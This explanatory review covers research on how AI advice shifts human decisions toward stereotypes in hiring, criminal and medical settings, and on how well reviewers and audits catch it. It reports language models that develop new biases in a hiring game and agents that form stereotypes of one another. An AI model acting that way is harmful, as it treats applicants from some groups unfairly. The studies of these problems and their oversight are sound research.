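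### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer first can compare it with the AI's, which might make mistakes easier to spot. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants rated guilt before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest did so afterwards.

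| Participants whose own judgment was correct | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI right (correct in both cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The first row suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's advice protects people from bad advice. The second shows that it also keeps them from using good advice. We would expect both results if the AI moves people towards its answer whether or not that answer is right.

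The protection did not last either. Participants who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them ended up correct, compared with 34.2% of those who had started with the assessment, and the difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright (25 of 150 in total). More (67) chose "medium", which suggests the AI made them doubt the witness statements without fully convincing them.

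In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly pointed to guilt, the average rating was 28 among people who had already seen the AI's assessment and 18 among those who had not.

Studies also found that it matters when people see AI advice, but that deciding first doesn't fully protect them from its influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when they saw the summaries before other customers' reviews, and when the summaries were negative. The medical professionals in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as the estimates they had already made. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. More experienced people relied on the AI less, which could protect them from its mistakes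 but also lead them to miss its good advice.

Another option is for the AI to help people weigh the evidence for different answers without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared such a design with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations led them to settle for less evidence and changed which mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Measuring only accuracy would not reveal this change, even if the extra mistakes all fell on one social group.

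### Protection against unfamiliar bias

Of these measures, researchers have tried only the association test against AI advice deliberately biased both towards and against stereotypes. The second American risk-score experiment partly tested having people decide before they see the advice, with scores that both raised and lowered estimates for Black and white defendants. The result was encouraging, but it may partly reflect a change in how the researchers measured influence.

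The evidence on the other measures is narrower. The professor experiment included only mistakes that fitted stereotypes, and the loan experiment included only bias against women. The parole experiment used balanced advice. The political warnings worked against arguments on either side of an issue, but those arguments were not recommendations about individuals from different social groups.

A measure that works against familiar discrimination could make unfamiliar bias worse. Suppose one white and one Black applicant compete for each of 100 analyst jobs, and the white applicant is better in half the cases. An AI recommends the Black applicant 60 times, 10 of them wrongly. A recruiter who has read that hiring AI tends to favour white applicants rechecks only the 40 recommendations for white applicants, which are all correct, and so misses all 10 mistakes. If the recruiter also rejects four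 of those 40 out of suspicion, Black applicants get 64 jobs instead of 60, and wrong decisions rise from 10 to 14.

A warning about bias that doesn't specify its direction might avoid this problem, because the recruiter would have reason to check both kinds of recommendation. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one that specified which side the model favored, so general warnings are worth testing on hiring decisions.

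## How accepted bias spreads beyond one decision

When a recruiter follows a biased recommendation, it can affect later decisions too. The hire is added to the employer's records, which a developer may use to train another model. The recruiter's idea of a good analyst may also change, and the recruiter may apply it later without any AI. Researchers have tested several of these steps, but they do not appear to have followed one social stereotype through all of them.

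| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Biased advice changes a decision | Shown in experiments |
| The decision enters a record | Follows from how organisations keep records |
| A model trained on the record copies or exaggerates the bias | Shown in the laboratory |
| Biased output changes beliefs about who does a job | Shown immediately after people saw the output |
| People repeat an AI's errors after the advice stops | Shown within one session, on a task with no social stereotype |
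| The bias grows each time the cycle repeats | Inferred |

### An AI whose errors balance out

Suppose an AI makes as many errors that fit a gender stereotype as errors that contradict it, so it has no bias on average. Its users could still become more biased if they took on more of the errors that fit. In the second first-impressions experiment by Allan and colleagues, users' choices showed 0.46 of the AI's bias when it matched the stereotype and 0.29 when it contradicted it. An equal mixture of the two gives

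½ × 0.46 − ½ × 0.29 = 0.085

Users would therefore lean toward the stereotype by 8.5% of the bias in each piece of advice, even though the AI's errors cancelled each other out.

But these ratios include any bias that people had before the advice, so the advice may not have caused the lean. If people start with a baseline bias *b* and both kinds of advice move them by the same amount *s*, the average is

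½(*b* + *s*) + ½(*b* − *s*) = *b*

The advice then adds nothing. The table shows two ways to get the same results.

| | No advice | Congruent advice | Incongruent advice | Average with advice | Added by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds move people by 0.375 | 0.085 | 0.46 | −0.29 | 0.085 | 0 |
| No baseline bias, unequal influence | 0 | 0.46 | −0.29 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

By the earlier estimate, the baseline bias in that experiment was at least 0.036, so the advice would have created a lean of about 0.05 at most. This also assumes that people respond to mixed advice as they did to advice that always pointed one way. They might trust an AI less after seeing it err in both directions.

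The direction of the AI's errors could matter more than how selectively people accept them. If 70% of the errors fit the stereotype, 30% contradict it, and both kinds move people by 0.375, the advice adds a net lean toward the stereotype of 0.7 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.15. That is about three times the largest lean that selective adherence could have created in the balanced case.

### From records to the next model

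If a recruiter rejects a good applicant on an AI's biased advice, the employer never sees how that person would have done the job, so it has no record that would reveal the mistake.

Hiring software already learns from past hiring. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers, trained its models on at least 50 people doing the job. If earlier recruiters favoured one group, the model learns from the employees they chose. However, pymetrics tries to remove group differences from its models, and the researchers did not trace the remaining differences to past hiring.

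The face-judging experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, show how a model can exaggerate a bias in its training data. The first 50 participants called 53% of the sets of faces more sad, although the correct figure was 50%. An image-recognition model trained on their answers called 65% of new sets more sad, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

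The exaggeration depended on how inconsistent the training answers were. When the researchers trained the model on accurate answers with a lean of 3 points added, its lean was also 3 points. A model trained on random answers with the same lean called every set more sad, because a model that can find no other pattern does best by always giving the more common answer. Recruiters often disagree about the same applicant, so a model trained on their decisions might exaggerate bias too, though these experiments did not test that.

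New participants then worked with the biased model. Beforehand, they called 49.9% of sets more sad. While working with the model, they answered each set before seeing its answer, and in these first answers they called 56.3% of sets more sad on average, rising to 61.4% in the last block. They had therefore learned the model's bias and were not merely copying its answers. Bias did not increase when people learned from other people's answers instead of a model's.

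One turn of this cycle took the lean from 3.1 points to 6.4. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the new answers in this experiment, but a simple calculation shows when growth would continue:

- The model multiplied the lean in its data by about 5 (15.3/3.1).
- People took on about 0.42 of the model's lean (6.4/15.3).
- The product is 2.1, and with any product above 1 the lean keeps growing until something limits it.

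If the model only copied its data, the product would be 0.42. If people also brought their own lean, *b*, to every turn, the total lean *L* would settle at about 1.7 times *b*, the solution to *L* = *b* + 0.42*L*. On these assumptions, developers could prevent runaway growth by stopping models from exaggerating, even if people followed them as much as before.

### Beliefs about who does a job

Some of the earliest evidence on how biased output affects beliefs comes from a 2015 study of image search results for occupations by Matthew Kay and colleagues. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) reports that the results exaggerated stereotypes and showed too few women compared with official employment figures. People rated results more highly when the results fitted stereotypes, which suggests that stereotypical output can look better to people, though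 a high rating is not a judgment that the output is fair. When the researchers changed the share of women in the results, people's beliefs about the share in the real occupation moved in the same direction, by about 7% according to *Representativeness and face-ism*.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, linked search results to hiring choices. They first searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, and later repeated the search in 52. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with greater gender inequality. The researchers suggest that a society's gender inequality shapes the algorithms' results, but a correlation between countries can't establish that.

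They then showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure jobs, such as peruker (a wigmaker). For each job, either 90% or 50% of the people pictured were men. Beforehand, most participants had assumed that a person in such a job would be a man. Afterwards, participants thought a woman was more likely 58% of the time when the results were balanced and 31% of the time when they showed mostly men. They also chose a woman over a man for the job more often after seeing balanced results.

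The mostly male results did not detectably change participants' existing beliefs. The difference came from the balanced results, which weakened an assumption people already had. In another experiment, results that were 90% male did make jobs seem more male, but results that were 70% female moved beliefs about three times as far in the other direction. This is the opposite of selective adherence, although people who already expect a man have less room to move further in that direction.

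Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring choices came through changed beliefs about who typically does the job. They varied only the images, though, so participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted could have affected both their stated beliefs and their hiring choices. Participants also knew almost nothing about perukers, and might hold more firmly to their beliefs about nurses or engineers. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues later studied familiar online sources in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024) and found that the growing use of images online makes gender bias significantly worse.

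### Errors that outlast the AI

A belief measured just after someone sees a page of images might fade within the hour. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop receiving its advice. Participants judged whether simulated tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on whether each sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI always gave wrong advice on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and correct advice on the rest. The table shows how often participants made errors on the 40/60 samples.

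| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI also repeated its error on new samples. In the second experiment, they classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's error 58% of the time, compared with 43% among people who had never worked with the AI.

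Practising alone first did not protect participants. Those who had done the task nearly perfectly by themselves made errors on 37% of the critical samples once the AI advised them. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not solve the problem either, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some.

The second phase immediately followed the first, so the experiments show only that the error persists for minutes. The samples also had nothing to do with social groups. People can evidently keep repeating an AI's error after its advice stops, even when no stereotype supports the error, but it is still unknown whether a stereotype would make the error last longer.

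*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a real case in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, possibly because they had worked out what the model relied on. The paper's own study found that warning people about AI errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they acquired.

### Recruiters with and without AI

The Danish records studied by Kaya and Bogers can be used to compare recruiters, AI and the two together. The table again shows women's chance of selection divided by men's.

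| Who made the selection | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| Recruiters who used the list, candidates taken from it | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the list, candidates found afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairest, but the evidence that it is fairer than recruiters alone is weaker than the paper suggests. The ratios for these two differ by 0.041, but the paper reports 0.063, which is the gap between recruiters alone and the candidates found after using the list. Recruiters also chose which vacancies to use the list for, often based on the industry or how hard the job looked, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start.

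Because the system hid candidates' names and gender, the records can't show whether recruiters accepted stereotypical recommendations more readily.

The overall ratios also combine opposite patterns in different occupations. Relative to the people available in each field, recruiters contacted men more often for electricians' jobs (0.59) and women more often for medical secretaries' jobs (2.43), in line with stereotypes. But they also contacted men more often for childcare jobs (0.73) and women more often for executive jobs (1.39). Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been trying to compensate for the shortage of one gender. The figures combine searches with and without AI.

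Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from decisions recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs. But the company did not retrain the model during the 27-month study, so the records can't show what happens when a model learns from decisions it has already influenced.

### One vendor and four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues examined pymetrics's recommendations on 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model then marked each applicant as recommended or not.

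Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, the ratio was significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data, and for Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black people, and 15% of those from Asian people, went to positions where the models disadvantaged their group.

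These disparities did not always match a stereotype. About 11% of computing and mathematical positions disadvantaged Asian applicants, whom Americans tend to stereotype as competent. But applicants came from many countries, so an American stereotype may be the wrong comparison.

In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI summary for the public, the researchers write that such tools "increase racial bias". Their data can't establish an increase because they don't show how the same employers would have screened the same people without the software.

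The data also don't show how hiring managers used the recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications and nobody could have read them all. If they are right, an employer accepts most of the advice in advance by deciding to interview only recommended applicants, so recruiters have no chance to find an individual rejection surprising.

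The same vendor's models can also reject a person repeatedly. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴).

The researchers compare their results with an earlier experiment in which 108 large US companies received 83,000 fictional applications. The companies' rejections overlapped about as much as expected by chance. But that experiment's designers had made the applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones, so shared software may explain only part of the overlap.

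Shared software does not have to leave more people unemployed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms use the same algorithm. But sharing an algorithm can change who those ten people are, which would be especially worrying if they usually came from the same social group.

### Biases with no stereotype behind them

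An AI that learns from its own decisions can develop a bias that matches no existing stereotype. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game set in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, a model filled a job, such as doctor or janitor, by choosing among four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It then learned whether the person it chose had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

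If a model appoints a Tufa doctor, the appointment will probably succeed. If the model keeps choosing Tufa doctors for that reason, it gets no evidence that Weki doctors would do equally well. Because it explores too little, a chance choice in the first few rounds becomes a lasting pattern.

The researchers divided the jobs into four types, according to whether people see them as high or low in competence and in warmth. If *p*ₖ is the share of a group's jobs that are of type *k*, the group's spread over the four types is its entropy:

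*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy is 2 when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types and 0 when they are all of one type. The researchers' stratification index is 2 minus the groups' average entropy, so a higher number means more segregation. If each group's jobs were split evenly between two types, the index would be 1.

| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
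| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading language models, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely split evenly among four types. The models gave the good jobs to different groups in different runs, so the invented names probably didn't trigger a hidden stereotype.

Among these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, the newer and larger ones segregated the groups more, although they usually did better on standard tests of bias. Those tests typically require only a single answer, so a model has no chance to learn a bias from experience.

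Segregation did not hurt the models' performance in the main game, because every choice was equally good. In another version, where each group was best at one type of job, two models identified the best group for a job only 26% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

More information about individuals reduced the problem. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The most effective instruction made diversity part of the model's goal. General appeals to fairness worked less well. However, an explicit diversity goal can reduce the number of successful hires if groups differ in relevant ways, such as education.

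AI systems can also develop biases when they interact with each other. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace of language-model agents that began without assigned biases. The agents developed stereotypes, which grew stronger as the rounds continued and when the researchers introduced a hierarchy.

Recruiters have no stereotype of an invented group such as the Weki, so an AI's bias against them would seem neither natural nor recognisably prejudiced. The résumé-screening experiment suggests that recruiters might still follow that bias if the applicants looked equal. The bias could then become a stereotype, because people who played the hiring game themselves ended up rating some of the invented groups as more competent or caring than others. Researchers have not yet tested whether people would learn the same thing from an AI's recommendations.

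### What reviewers and auditors can catch

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies partly on human review of high-risk AI systems, which include those that recruit or select workers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, remaining aware of automation bias, and disregarding or reversing its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. As passed, the Act applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

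Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias but not selective adherence, the tendency to follow AI advice more when it matches stereotypes. A reviewer who questions only surprising recommendations can override the AI often and still make the resulting decisions more stereotypical.

Reviewers can catch some errors that contradict the evidence in front of them, as most participants did in the Dutch teacher experiments, but they are much less likely to catch a pattern of bias across many cases. Suppose an AI chooses the white applicant in 60% of cases where a white and a Black applicant are equally good. In 20 such cases, it would choose 12 white applicants on average, but an unbiased system would choose 12 or more about a quarter of the time. A reviewer would have to keep count over around 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical test.

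Reviewers also can't correct decisions they never see. If an AI removes 40% of applicants before a recruiter opens the list, the recruiter may catch a weak candidate the AI recommended, but not a strong one it rejected. An algorithm also helped choose which cases officials reviewed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Audits are better suited to finding patterns. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates.

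The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that this has limited the law's effect. An employer can argue that its recruiters make the real decisions, so having a human reviewer may help it avoid an audit of the tool.

Bommasani and colleagues also criticise city guidance that appears to let auditors combine a vendor's data from different jobs and employers. Combining data across jobs is especially likely to hide bias that matches stereotypes, because that bias favours different groups for different jobs. The example below uses invented figures.

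| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems analyst | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Housekeeper | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs combined | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths test for each job but looks perfectly balanced when the auditor combines them.

An audit that covers only the tool will miss bias that recruiters add, even if each job is audited separately. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for analyst jobs. If recruiters accept 90% of the white applicants it recommends and 70% of the Black applicants, they interview 45 white people and 35 Black people. The ratio of Black to white interview rates is 0.78, below four fifths, although the tool recommended both groups at the same rate. An auditor has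 to examine the interviews as well as the recommendations to find that gap. The auditor also needs to know whom the same recruiters would have chosen without the tool in order to tell whether its advice caused the gap.
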